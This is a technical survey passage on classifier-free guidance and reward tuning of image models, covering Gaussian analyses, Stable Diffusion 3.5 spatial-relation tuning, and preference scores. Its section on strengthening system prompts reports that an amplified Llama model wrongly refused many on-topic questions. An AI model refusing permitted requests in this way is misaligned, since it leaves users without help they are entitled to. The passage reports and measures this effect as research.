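Guidance at $w=3$ therefore triples the effect of any prompt change on the target's log-odds, including the slight effect a paraphrase may have.

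The unprompted term makes guidance differ from sharpening the prompted model. Suppose 90% of a model's pictures have a white background whatever the prompt. Sharpening would push that share toward 100%, but the guidance target leaves it at 90% because the background carries no information about the prompt. For the untuned model in the cup and umbrella example, the target at $w=3$ raises the share of pictures with the cup on the correct side from 75% to 96% and keeps all eight styles. Within-prompt entropy falls from 3.81 to 3.22 bits, while information about the prompt rises from 0.19 to 0.78 bits.

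Entropy can rise before it falls as the guidance scale $w$ increases. If a feature appears in 1% of all pictures but in 10% of the pictures for a certain prompt, it appears in 55% of pictures under the target distribution at $w=2$ and 93% at $w=3$. Outputs therefore vary more in this feature as $w$ goes from 1 to 2, then less as it goes from 2 to 3.

### A Gaussian example

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) gives an example in which everything can be calculated. The prompt $c$ and the output $x$ are single numbers. Prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$, and outputs follow $p(x\mid c)=N(c,1)$. Pooling the outputs of all prompts gives $p(x)=N(0,2)$.

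Up to a constant, the logarithm of the guidance target is

$$-\frac{w}{2}(x-c)^2+\frac{w-1}{4}x^2.$$

Completing the square gives a normal distribution with mean $\frac{2w}{w+1}c$ and variance $\frac{2}{w+1}$. At $w=3$ the mean is $1.5c$ and the variance is 0.5, so the outputs for one prompt have half their original variance, and their mean moves 1.5 units when the prompt moves by one.

Fisher information combines these two changes. It measures how precisely $c$ can be estimated from one output. For a normal distribution whose variance doesn't depend on $c$, it is the squared rate of change of the mean divided by the variance. Here it rises from 1 to $1.5^2/0.5=4.5$, with a factor of 2 from the smaller variance and a factor of 2.25 from the stronger response. The KL divergence between the outputs for two prompts that differ by $\delta$ is half the Fisher information times $\delta^2$, so it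 also grows by a factor of 4.5.

The mean overshoots because the output that best identifies a prompt differs from the most typical output for that prompt. Given an output $x$, the prompt follows $N(x/2,\,1/2)$, so the output that makes $c$ most probable is $2c$, whereas a typical output for $c$ lies near $c$. As $w$ increases, the target approaches a single point at $2c$.

### What guided samplers produce

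Guided samplers do not sample from this target exactly, even with perfect scores. Bradley and Nakkiran solve the example for two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM. DDPM adds fresh noise at every step, while DDIM is deterministic once the starting noise is drawn. They report the variances for $c=0$. Solving the same equations for other values of $c$ gives the means and the last two columns below.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Fisher information | $I(C;Y)$ in bits |
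|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance ($w=1$) | $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Target at $w=3$ | $1.5c$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.23 |
| DDPM at $w=3$ | $1.75c$ | 0.39 | 7.9 | 1.58 |
| DDIM at $w=3$ | $2c$ | 0.25 | 16 | 2.04 |

In this example, the error makes both effects stronger. The outputs of both samplers vary less than the target and respond more to the prompt.

The error arises because guidance reweights the noisy distribution at each step, whereas sampling the target would require reweighting the clean images and then adding noise, and these operations do not commute. Lu gives the exact difference for a scale $w$ measured from the unprompted model. At a noisy image, guidance averages the probability of the prompt over all the clean images that the noisy image could become, then raises the average to the power $w$. The target requires raising each probability to that power before averaging. Suppose a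 noisy image could become either of two equally likely pictures, for which $p(c\mid x)$ is 0.9 and 0.1. At $w=3$, guidance uses $0.5^3=0.125$, but the correct value is 0.365.

The consequences can be larger than in the Gaussian example. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies two classes of data that never overlap. The class of any output is therefore certain, so all outputs of a class earn the same reward and the target is the same at every scale above 1. Yet as the scale increases, the samples crowd toward the edge of their class that is farthest from the other class, where the extreme examples are called "archetypes". Guidance here reduces variety without increasing the reward.

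They also prove that a very small error in the learned scores can send samples outside the data if the guidance scale is large enough. During sampling, a strongly guided path first moves past the edge of the data and later returns. The network has seen few examples in that outer region, and an error there can prevent the path from returning.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact distribution that a deterministic guided sampler produces. It is the usual target multiplied by

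$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 w(w-1)\int g^2(t)\,\|s(x_t\mid c)-s(x_t)\|^2\,dt\Big),$$

where $g$ sets the amount of noise at each time and the integral follows the sampling path that ends at the output. The extra factor penalises outputs whose paths pass through regions where the prompted and unprompted scores differ greatly.

Jiang and Ma test the formula on ten points around a circle, with a prompt that doubles the probability of four neighbouring points. Those four should remain equally common at every guidance scale $w$, but the rarest appeared 0.67 times as often as the most common at $w=3$, and only 0.10 times as often at $w=9$. The two points that almost vanished were at the ends of the group, next to points that the prompt makes less likely. The formula predicted the sampled proportions to within about 2% in total variation. Applying less guidance during the noisiest steps raised the ratio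 at $w=9$ to 0.81, which means much of this loss is avoidable.

### Variety and prompt fidelity as the scale rises

Jiang and Ma also measured both quantities on Stable Diffusion models. They drew sixteen images for each of 100 prompts and computed the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct images. On a separate set of 1,000 images they computed the CLIP score, which measures how closely an image matches its caption according to a model trained on images and text. These are their results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a constant scale:

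| $w$ | Vendi score, out of 16 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.99 | 30.54 |
| 7 | 5.01 | 31.48 |
| 11 | 4.81 | 31.48 |
| 15 | 4.87 | 31.48 |
| 19 | 5.08 | 31.25 |
| 23 | 5.33 | 30.98 |

Up to $w=7$, variety falls and prompt fidelity rises, as the theory predicts. Beyond that, fidelity stops improving. The Vendi score rises again after $w=11$, but Jiang and Ma attribute this to distorted colours and broken shapes, which make images differ without adding useful variety. They used eight sampling steps, compared with fifty in their circle experiment, which may worsen the distortion at high scales.

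Real photographs averaged a CLIP score of 30.57 with their own captions, so at $w=7$ the generated images matched the captions better than the photographs did. This resembles the overshoot in the Gaussian example. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) reports another possible sign of overshoot in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the model's internal image representations grow larger and the colours more saturated as the guidance scale rises.

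On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Backour and colleagues found that the CLIP score (on a scale of 0 to 1) rose from 0.2613 at $w=1.6$ to 0.2714 at 4.1, and then only to 0.2740 at 11.5. In one of their tests, recall, which estimates how much of the range of real images the generated ones cover, was highest without guidance ($w=1$). Recall pools images from many prompts, so it is closer to $H(Y)$ than to within-prompt entropy. Guidance increases pooled spread in the Gaussian example, but it reduces real models' coverage of the data.

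A higher CLIP score shows that images fit their prompts better on average, but it is not a minimal-pair test and could rise partly because the images become clearer. Backour and colleagues offer evidence that much of the improvement in image quality has little to do with the prompt. They point out that the unprompted half of the network receives less training and makes larger errors, so guidance also moves the sampler away from a weaker model.

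To separate the two explanations, the paper compares the predictions of a small model trained on labelled photographs with those of a much larger one. At high noise, the difference that guidance amplifies was almost entirely label information, and applying guidance there worsened FID (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better). At lower noise, where guidance improved FID by 4 to 10%, the difference was smaller than the small model's error.

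They also give a separate reason for the loss of variety. Two fixed networks make similar errors on similar noisy images, and guidance enlarges those errors, so it pushes many neighbouring paths toward the same result. This could happen even if the prompt played no part. In their two-dimensional example, correlated errors concentrated the samples in fewer clusters.

However, FID does not measure whether an image follows its prompt, so these results do not rule out an increase in wanted sensitivity at high noise. Backour and colleagues acknowledge that their model of guidance leaves out the conditioning information, which may add a push toward the prompt. The two effects occur together in guided images, but some of the lost variety is probably unrelated to the gain in fidelity.

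### From guidance to tuning

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, apply the link between guidance and reward tuning to control tasks, where a model chooses an action in a given situation. They label each action in a fixed dataset as good or bad according to its advantage $A$, which is how much better it is than the average action in that situation. One network learns to produce actions both with the label "good" and with no label, and guidance then amplifies the difference between the two. In the ideal case, guidance multiplies each action's probability under $\hat\pi$, the policy behind the data, by $f(A)^w$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Frans and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as $\hat\pi$ whenever $f$ is non-negative and increases with the advantage. With $f=\exp(A)$, the new policy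 is the KL-regularised optimum at $\beta=1/w$, so a developer can adjust the strength of the reward by changing $w$ while sampling, rather than retraining the model for every $\beta$.

Performance rose with the scale up to a point and then fell. In tasks where the label was a goal to reach, guidance sometimes doubled the success rate of ordinary imitation. In the experiments with good and bad labels, $f$ is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing, and the ideal formula gives the same target at every positive $w$. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this but report that changing $w$ can still help. The improvement must come from the sampler departing from its target, as in the non-overlapping classes that Chidambaram and colleagues studied.

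Guidance makes image models more sensitive to prompts because it amplifies the prompt's effect. Guidance on a label such as "good" need not increase this sensitivity. If the label favoured the same bright pictures for every prompt, amplifying its effect would act as a prompt-independent reward.

Tuning can build some of the benefits of guidance into the model itself. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a series of image models whose last main training stage is reinforcement learning with a method similar to GRPO. The rewards cover general attractiveness, prompt following, legible text and correct structure. For prompt following, a judge model checks each image against a list of requirements drawn from its prompt. Lee and colleagues ran this entire stage without guidance and found that it brought unguided samples "much closer to guided samples early in training".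 Users can still turn on guidance after training to improve quality further. The report gives no figures for how close unguided samples came to guided ones, or for the variety of the images before and after this stage.

It does describe a loss of variety in a companion language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones. When Lee and colleagues tuned this model on the quality of the resulting images, it could settle on one safe style. They added a reward for visual differences among images generated from the same prompt. When they gradually reduced the weight of this reward, the loss of variety returned, so they kept the reward active throughout training.

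*DiffusionNFT* (2025) tunes a model without using guidance at any stage. It compares good and bad images that the model has generated and uses the contrast to choose the direction of each update. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the objects, colours, counts and positions specified in the prompt, the model's score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. The earlier method Flow-GRPO used guidance and took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. Some of DiffusionNFT's increase replaces what guidance would normally provide, because the starting score of 0.24 was measured without guidance. The rest of the increase shows that tuning on a prompt-dependent reward can make a model follow its prompts closely without the second run of the network that guidance requires at each step.

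These results are consistent with guidance and tuning moving a model in a similar direction, but they do not show that the resulting distributions are the same. A tuned model might need less guidance because, by the log-odds identity, guidance at scale $w$ multiplies the whole effect of a prompt change by $w$, including any increase from tuning. The next section follows this interaction step by step in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

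### Strengthening a system prompt

Language models allow a similar operation. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, use it to strengthen a system message, the instruction that sets a model's role before the user writes anything. At each token, they run the model once with the chosen system message and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The next token comes from

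$$\text{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}}+\alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}}-z^{\text{def}})\big),$$

where $z$ stands for the scores that the model turns into token probabilities. This is the guidance rule with $w=1+\alpha$ and the default message in place of an empty prompt. As with images, applying the rule at every step does not give the corresponding target for the whole text. Dong and colleagues used temperature zero throughout, so their experiments measure changes in behaviour but not in variety.

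At $\alpha=1$, all five models tested followed formatting and length instructions more often, with strict accuracy rising by between 1.1 and 8.5 percentage points. At $\alpha=2$, strict accuracy fell below its starting level in four of the five.

The changes were much larger when the instruction conflicted with a model's usual behaviour. When Dong and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-14B to answer mathematics problems as a weak student, it still got 91% right. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% at $\alpha=1$ and 11% at $\alpha=2$. But when the same model played a strong student, its accuracy also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5% at $\alpha=2$, so the stronger setting damaged an ability it should have preserved.

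A test of specialist assistants shows the same problem. The system message restricts the model to a subject such as medicine, and the model should refuse other questions. At $\alpha=1$, Llama-3.1-8B refused 61% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 18%, but it accepted 73% of on-topic questions, down from 99%. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance as stable or rising, which does not match their results for this method.

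They remedied this by replacing the general default with a contrasting message that described an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. At $\alpha=3$, Llama then refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of on-topic ones. The more specific contrast amplified the intended change with much less of the unintended one, so the choice of contrast matters as much as the scale.

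Dong and colleagues also reworded the formatting instructions in five ways without changing their meaning. Across the wordings, strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% at $\alpha=1$. The spread fell from about 7 points to 3.6, even though the log-odds identity implies that guidance enlarges the effect of a paraphrase.

The two are compatible because accuracy depends on probabilities rather than log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of obeying an instruction are −2 under the default message, and 0.5 and 1 under two wordings of the instruction. The model then obeys the two wordings 62% and 73% of the time. At $\alpha=1$ the log-odds become 3 and 4, so the gap between them doubles, but the model obeys 95% and 98% of the time. As with sharpening, a paraphrase has less visible effect once every wording clearly favours the same behaviour. In the experiment,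 amplification did not remove the effect of wording, since the wording with the highest accuracy without amplification had the lowest with it.

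## Stable Diffusion 3.5 learns to tell left from right

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is Stability AI's open text-to-image model. When a prompt asks for one object left of, right of, above or below another, its images get this right 16% of the time. Liu and colleagues raised this to 94% by tuning the model with Flow-GRPO, their version of GRPO for flow models. The reward was a check by a program that finds and counts objects. It did not measure what people like, so this is reward tuning but not preference tuning. The case suits the theory well because the program's rules define exactly how the reward depends on the prompt.

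### How Flow-GRPO trains the model

GRPO needs random sampling steps, both to produce varied attempts and to compute how probable each attempt was. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise $\epsilon$ at every step:

$$x_{\text{next}}=\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}.$$

The mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network and includes a correction that keeps the distribution of images at each noise level the same as under the ordinary sampler. The amount of noise $\sigma_t$ is a setting that training cannot change, with $a=0.7$ in the released models.

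A language model's network computes the probabilities at each step, so tuning can make a step more or less random. Here, each step is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, and a Gaussian's entropy depends only on its spread. Tuning therefore doesn't change the entropy of the whole path from noise to image. The finished images can still become less varied, because the network can learn to turn many different noise samples into nearly the same image.

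For each prompt, the software generates a group of 24 images, using ten steps instead of the usual forty to save time, and bases the GRPO update on their scores. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.04. Because the steps of the tuned and reference models have the same variance, the penalty at each step is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance.

The reward uses the object detector and rules of the GenEval benchmark. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the scores for prompts about position. For "a cup left of an umbrella", an image with one cup and one umbrella scores 1 if the cup is on the left and 0.75 otherwise. If one object is missing or appears twice, the score is one third.

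When the prompt says "left of", a picture with the cup on the left therefore scores 0.25 more than one with the cup on the right, and 0.25 less when the prompt says "right of". Changing that one word changes the reward gap by 0.5. By the log-odds identity, at $\beta=0.04$ this would add 12.5 to the word's effect on the log-odds between the two pictures. This estimate is rough, since Flow-GRPO rescales the rewards and penalises every step rather than the finished image, but it suggests that a reward difference of 0.25 is enough to separate the outputs for the two prompts almost completely.

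### Which skills improved, and by how much

Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which was in the training set. The original and tuned models started from the same initial noise and used the ordinary sampler without added randomness. An image counted as correct only if it contained exactly the requested objects. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 91% under this rule, and from 64% to 94% on the same images under the official rule, which allows extra objects.

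| Skill | Correct images | Prompts solved in 32 tries | Original images needed to match one tuned image | Distance between images for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 4 | 0.30 → 0.23 |
| Two objects | 50% → 95% | 99% → 99% | 10 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| Counting | 55% → 94% | 99% → 100% | 8 | 0.31 → 0.20 |
| Colours | 71% → 89% | 96% → 97% | 5 | 0.31 → 0.24 |
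| Two objects, each with its own colour | 37% → 79% | 90% → 98% | 8 | 0.39 → 0.26 |
| Spatial relations | 16% → 94% | 69% → 100% | more than 128 | 0.39 → 0.22 |

The fourth column is the number of images the original model must generate for the chance that at least one is correct to match the chance that a single image from the tuned model is correct. The last column is based on eight images for each of 200 prompts.

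For the skills in the first four rows, the original model could already solve 347 of the 353 prompts if it had enough tries. Tuning made the successes more frequent, which Zhang and Liu call "sharpening", and there was almost no room for it to do anything else. They count a skill as sharpened if 32 or fewer images from the original model match one from the tuned model, and the share of prompts solved in 32 tries rises by at most two percentage points. This meaning is looser than in the theory above, where every log-odds grew by the same factor.

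On spatial relations, however, the original model failed in all 32 tries on 31 of the 100 prompts, including "a cup left of an umbrella". The tuned model followed those 31 prompts in 93% of its images, and the cup prompt in all 32. Zhang and Liu call a change "unlocking" when even 32 images from the original model cannot match one from the tuned model.

A relation prompt's success rate after tuning hardly depends on its rate before tuning. Relation prompts that the original model solved 0, 1–2, 3–8 and 9–16 times out of 32 ended with success rates of 93%, 91%, 97% and 95%. For the other five skills, prompts grouped the same way ended at 31%, 44%, 82% and 93%. If tuning only made existing successes more frequent, the relation prompts that started with the fewest successes should also have ended lowest.

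Most of the "unlocked" prompts were already possible for the original model, which solved 20 of the 31 at least once in 128 tries, and the cup prompt four times. Its problem was mostly the layout. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. Over all relation prompts, the share of images with both objects present exactly once rose from 40% to 96%. Among those images, the share with the right arrangement rose from 39% to 98%.

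### How success on one prompt reaches another

The model can learn only from differences between the images in a group. If a fraction $p$ of images succeed, all 24 images in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^{24}$, which is 47% at the cup prompt's rate of 4 in 128. The model can still learn to draw both objects from such a group, because doing so raises the score, but it can't learn where to put them.

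The missing information can come from other prompts, because one network handles them all. To first order, a training step on prompt $c$ changes the log-probability of an image path $\tau'$ for another prompt $c'$ by

$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau'\mid c')^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta J(c),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J(c)$ is the training objective for $c$. The product is positive if the same change to the weights would help on both prompts. Zhang and Liu argue that relation prompts fail for a common reason, namely that the original model arranges objects with little regard to the relation word. Successes on the easier prompts would then also correct the harder ones. Relation prompts made up 41% of the training samples, so there were many such successes. Zhang and Liu did not measure the gradients themselves, but they tested what the explanation predicts.

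They ran their own smaller training, leaving 20 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object out of every training prompt. A run on all skills stopped after 14,000 images and produced only sharpening, with each tuned image worth about two original ones. A second run used only relation prompts:

| Images generated in training | Success, both objects seen in training | Success, neither object seen |
|---|---|---|
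| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 25% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 31% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 40% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 42% |

Both groups improved equally at first. The difference appeared later and was largest on prompts that the original model had never solved. After 78,000 images, the success rate on these prompts was 45% with familiar objects and 14% when neither object was familiar. Nine of the 59 prompts with familiar objects had not appeared in training, and the model did as well on them as on the other 50. So it had not memorised prompts, but it had not learned one general rule for "left" either. This was a single run, and it is unclear why progress stopped after 78,000 images.

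The released model trained for much longer and on all 80 kinds of object. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested it on objects that the reward's detector cannot recognise. On 19 prompts such as "a crown right of a sunflower", success rose from 22% to 92%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that longer training extends the skill well beyond the objects that earned rewards.

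The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective treats each prompt separately, so it cannot predict any of this. If a correct image scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the solution raises the log-odds of a correct image by $1/\beta$ on every prompt. Bhatnagar found an average rise of 1.80, which multiplies the odds by about six. The rise varied far more between prompts than chance would explain and was larger where the original model was weaker. The average rise on every prompt would give 61.5% correct images, but the tuned model reached 68.0%.

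### Checking the result with people

Zhang and Liu scored their images with the same detector that supplied the training reward, so some of the improvement could have come from images that suit the detector. Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts and had three people label images from both models without knowing which model had made each image.

The study compares the tuned model with best-of-N, a method that generates $N$ images from the original model and keeps the best. Bhatnagar calls the smallest $N$ that matches one tuned image the exchange rate. When automatic judges choose and score the images, the exchange rate is 7.5 over all prompts, but it is 3.9 for prompts that do not mention position and more than 32 for those that do.

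Human labelling showed the same split. On the 79 prompts about position, the labeller found a correct image among eight from the original model for 52% of prompts, while a single image from the tuned model was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, three images from the original model were enough to match one from the tuned model. The labeller saw the original model's images one after another and could stop at the first correct one, which may have favoured that model. If so, the true gap on position is larger.

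The automatic judges' scores differed more when a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, chose the best of 16 original images. The chosen image scored 5.5 points below one tuned image with human judges, 10.8 points below with a detector similar to the training reward, and 0.5 points above with a second vision-language model.

The judges erred for different reasons. The detector accepted 90% of the tuned images that people had called correct, but only 79% of the correct images chosen from the original model. Most of this difference came from its colour check. The vision-language judge accepted 35% of the wrong images chosen from the original model, compared with 19% of the wrong tuned images. A similar model had chosen each of the original model's images from 16 candidates, so the mistakes in them tended to be ones that such models miss.

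The GenEval reward is even more uneven than Bhatnagar's detector, so the gains in Zhang and Liu's table are probably somewhat too large for skills that involve colour. The result for position is more reliable, because people rated one tuned image 37 points ahead of the best of 16 on those prompts, about the same margin as under the automatic rule.

Bhatnagar also counted the prompts that only one of the two models solved in 128 tries. There were 20 for the tuned model and 3 for the original. Thirteen of the 20 specified a position. With 1,024 tries, the original model solved half of the 20. Most of the remaining ten combined a position with odd colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

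### How far apart the two prompts must be

Zhang and Liu did not compare swapped pairs of prompts, so the following conclusions about input sensitivity are inferences from their success rates.

Let $E$ be the set of images with exactly one A to the left of exactly one B. If the model succeeds 94% of the time on "A left of B", then $E$ has probability at least 0.94 under that prompt. No image in $E$ can be correct for "A right of B", so if the model also succeeds 94% of the time on that prompt, $E$ has probability at most 0.06 under it. The total variation distance between two distributions is at least the difference in the probability they give to any set, so here it is at least $0.94-0.06=0.88$. Someone who saw one image could tell which of the two prompts produced it at least 94% of the time.

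Zhang and Liu also report that the tuned model succeeded on 98% of images for "left of" and 92% for "right of", which gives a bound of 0.90. The human figure of 92% for position prompts gives about 0.85. The "left" and "right" test prompts used different objects, so the bound assumes the rates would be similar if the same objects were swapped.

Before tuning, the success rate was 8% for each word. The bound on total variation is then useless, because $0.08+0.08-1$ is negative, so the original model's outputs for the two prompts could already have differed in some other way. The effect on $E$ can still be bounded. If $E$ had a probability of 0.08 under "left of", changing the word to "right of" could lower that probability by at most 0.08, whereas after tuning the same change lowers it by at least 0.90.

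Some of this increase comes from the tuned model drawing both objects more often, but wanted sensitivity to this one word also rose greatly among images that contain both. In those images, the original model arranged the objects correctly 21% of the time for each word, so changing "left" to "right" could lower the probability of the "left" arrangement by at most 0.21. The tuned model arranged them correctly almost 100% of the time for "left of" and 96% of the time for "right of", so the same change now lowers that probability by at least about 0.96.

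### What happened to variety

Over the same training, images for a single prompt became more alike. The pairwise image distance that Zhang and Liu measured fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Among correct images alone, on the 127 prompts with enough of them to compare, it fell from 0.34 to 0.24. Having fewer wrong images also reduces variety, because images can be wrong in many ways, but this explains little of the overall fall.

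Bhatnagar found a similar loss using the Vendi score. At the same guidance scale, 32 images for one prompt counted as 4.86 distinct images before tuning and 3.08 after. The tuned model often repeats one composition, with the two objects side by side on a plain background.

The reward did not require this, since a model could place the cup correctly in many different scenes and score just as well. Zhang and Liu's explanation is that the network responds smoothly to its starting noise, so training that makes one successful image more likely also pulls the images generated from neighbouring noises toward it. As the model repeats its successes more often, more of its other images disappear.

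However, the loss of variety and the gain in sensitivity are only loosely connected. Images from single-object prompts lost about a fifth of their variety, although these prompts specify no arrangement and the training set contained none of them. In Bhatnagar's data, the prompts that gained the most accuracy also tended to lose the most variety, but the correlation was only 0.24.

Liu and colleagues trained a version of the model without the KL penalty. In Zhang and Liu's tests, all its images had the same pale background and almost the same composition. Yet it succeeded on 92% of relation images, slightly fewer than the version with the penalty, so the extra loss of variety brought no extra sensitivity to position. It also lost abilities that the other version had gained. The prompt "A cow and a horse" succeeded in 9 of 32 images with the original model, 30 after tuning with the penalty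 and 3 after tuning without it.

### A purple bear stays a toy

For some prompts, tuning with the KL penalty hardly changed the images. Given "a purple bear", the original model drew a purple toy every time. The detector has a separate category for teddy bears, so it marked every image wrong. The model tuned with the penalty still drew the toy in all 32 images, while the one tuned without it drew a purple animal in all 32. The results for "a brown orange" were similar. With the penalty the fruit stayed orange, and without it the model drew a dried brown slice.

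Zhang and Liu attribute the difference to the penalty. Learning to place cups and laptops does not help the model with purple bears, and drawing the animal instead of the toy would move it away from the reference model. A lack of successful examples may also matter, since the original model produced no accepted purple bear in 128 tries. Bhatnagar cautions that the two versions may differ in other ways, such as the length of training, so comparing them does not isolate the penalty's effect.

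A toy is also a reasonable interpretation of "a purple bear", and the penalty here preserved it even though the detector rejected it. Tuning made the model much more sensitive to the words for position, but not to every word the reward depended on.

### Tuning acts early and guidance acts later

As the previous section described, guidance multiplies the effect that a prompt already has, so it can help little if "left" and "right" hardly change the original model's predictions. In Bhatnagar's development tests, raising the guidance scale from 4.5 to 7 increased the share of correct images only from 43.6% to 45.3%. Tuning with the reward added a new effect to the small one the words already had, and raised the share by 27 points on the main test prompts.

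Bhatnagar also started each image with one model and finished it with the other, using 33 prompts where tuning had helped a lot. When the tuned model ran the first 8 of 40 steps and the original model ran the rest, 89% of the improvement remained. When the original model ran the first 8 steps instead, only 30% remained. Half of the improvement was in place after about three and a half steps, when the image was still 97% noise.

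Guidance took effect later. When Bhatnagar switched it off after 8 steps, only 36% of its benefit remained, and it had to run for 10 steps to keep half. The earliest steps set the rough layout of an image, so it makes sense that a reward for position acts during them. Because Bhatnagar chose these prompts for their large gains, other kinds of improvement may not follow the same timing.

The KL penalty may also contribute. Substituting the noise setting of Liu and colleagues into their formula gives the cost of changing the network's predicted velocity $v$ at one step:

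$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac a2+\frac1a\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

The factor $(1-t)/t$ is about 0.03 at $t=0.97$ and 1 at $t=0.5$, so the same change in velocity incurs a penalty about 32 times smaller near the start than halfway through. The model can therefore rearrange the layout early with a much smaller penalty than it would incur for changes made once the image has taken shape.

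### A direct test with minimal pairs

The total variation bound covers only wanted sensitivity. A measure called SemVarEffect tests both kinds. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, start from a sentence such as "a mouse chasing a cat". They reorder it once so that the meaning changes ("a cat chasing a mouse") and once so that it stays the same, for example by using the passive. The model under test draws one image for each sentence. A vision-language model then gives a score $S(T,I)$ between 0 and 1 for how well image $I$ fits sentence $T$. For two sentences $T$ and $T'$ with images $I$ and $I'$, the measured change is

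$$\gamma=|S(T,I')-S(T,I)|+|S(T',I')-S(T',I)|.$$

An ideal model would score about 1 when the meaning changes and 0 when it does not. SemVarEffect is the first score minus the second. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the predecessor of the model that Liu and colleagues tuned, scored 0.36 and 0.29 with GPT-4o as the judge. Its images changed almost as much when the meaning stayed the same as when it changed.

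Zhu and colleagues also applied the measure to tuned versions of an older image model, Stable Diffusion XL. The training images had high fit scores and clear differences between the reordered sentences. These are the results of DPO when it changed the part of the model that generates the image:

| Category | Change when the meaning changes | Change when it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.33 → 0.43 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
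| Absolute location | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.34 → 0.31 |
| Height | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| Direction | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.26 |

Tuning mostly increased wanted sensitivity for colour, but mostly increased unwanted sensitivity for height and direction. When DPO changed the text encoder instead, unwanted sensitivity rose in all four categories, and for height it more than doubled to 0.53. The poor results for height and direction may partly reflect a lack of data, since each had only 200 to 300 candidate training examples, compared with about 4,400 for colour.

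The measure has two weaknesses. With one image per sentence, random differences between images add to both numbers. Because the measure uses absolute values, a model that always draws the opposite of what the sentence describes can also get full marks. Even so, the log-odds identity allows both numbers to increase when a reward responds to wording as well as meaning.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the same model on 80 images of a cat chasing a dog and 80 of a dog chasing a cat. When tested on chases between a mouse and a cat, it got only 3 of 30 images right in each direction, and it got 4 or 5 of 30 right for a bull and a man. Flow-GRPO succeeded with new objects after training on about 20,000 different relation prompts, which fits the idea that a model must be rewarded for a skill across many prompts before the skill generalises.

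It is less certain whether Flow-GRPO also increased unwanted sensitivity. Its training prompts all followed GenEval's fixed templates, and so did Bhatnagar's new prompts. Bhatnagar cites another group's finding that a model tuned with Flow-GRPO on GenEval loses accuracy when the prompts are reworded. To attribute that loss to tuning, one would also need to know how much the same rewording affects the original model.

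## Image models tuned toward what people find attractive

The reward in the previous section came from a program with explicit rules about objects and their positions. Developers more often tune image models on scores learned from people's choices, which is preference tuning in the full sense. These scores reflect both how well an image fits its prompt and how good it looks, in unknown proportions.

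### How the scores learn what people like

PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) are two widely used scores. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data for each. For PickScore, people typed any prompt they liked into a web application, saw two generated images, and picked one or declared a tie. HPSv2's data contain about 434,000 images, in pairs that two different models generated from the same prompt. For each pair, one person chose an image. Training then raises the score of the chosen image above that of the rejected one.

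People always compare images made for the same prompt. If both images show the requested cat, they often choose based on lighting, colour saturation or composition. The same tastes recur across thousands of prompts, so a scorer can predict many choices from the images alone. On HPSv2's pairs, it can also do well by recognising the look of the better model's images. The prompt matters when one image fits it better than the other, or when it calls for an unusual look, such as the dim light of a cellar.

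The form of the scores leaves room for this. Both are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, the model behind the CLIP score. One network turns the prompt into a vector $f(c)$, another turns the image into a vector $g(y)$, and the score is their dot product times a constant $\tau$. If $\bar f$ is the average vector over all prompts, then

$$r(c,y)=\tau\,\bar f\cdot g(y)+\tau\,\big(f(c)-\bar f\big)\cdot g(y).$$

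The first term is a prompt-independent reward, which can be large if the vectors for different prompts point in similar directions. When the prompt changes from $c$ to $c'$, the reward gap between two images changes by $\tau\,(f(c)-f(c'))\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_2))$. If the text network gives "left of" and "right of" nearly the same vector, training on the score can do little to help an image model distinguish the two phrases.

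Liu, Li and colleagues warn that tuning on PickScore may make not-safe-for-work images more common even when the prompt does not ask for them, because PickScore's training data include many prompts for such images. They see this as a likely effect of the prompt-independent part of the score.

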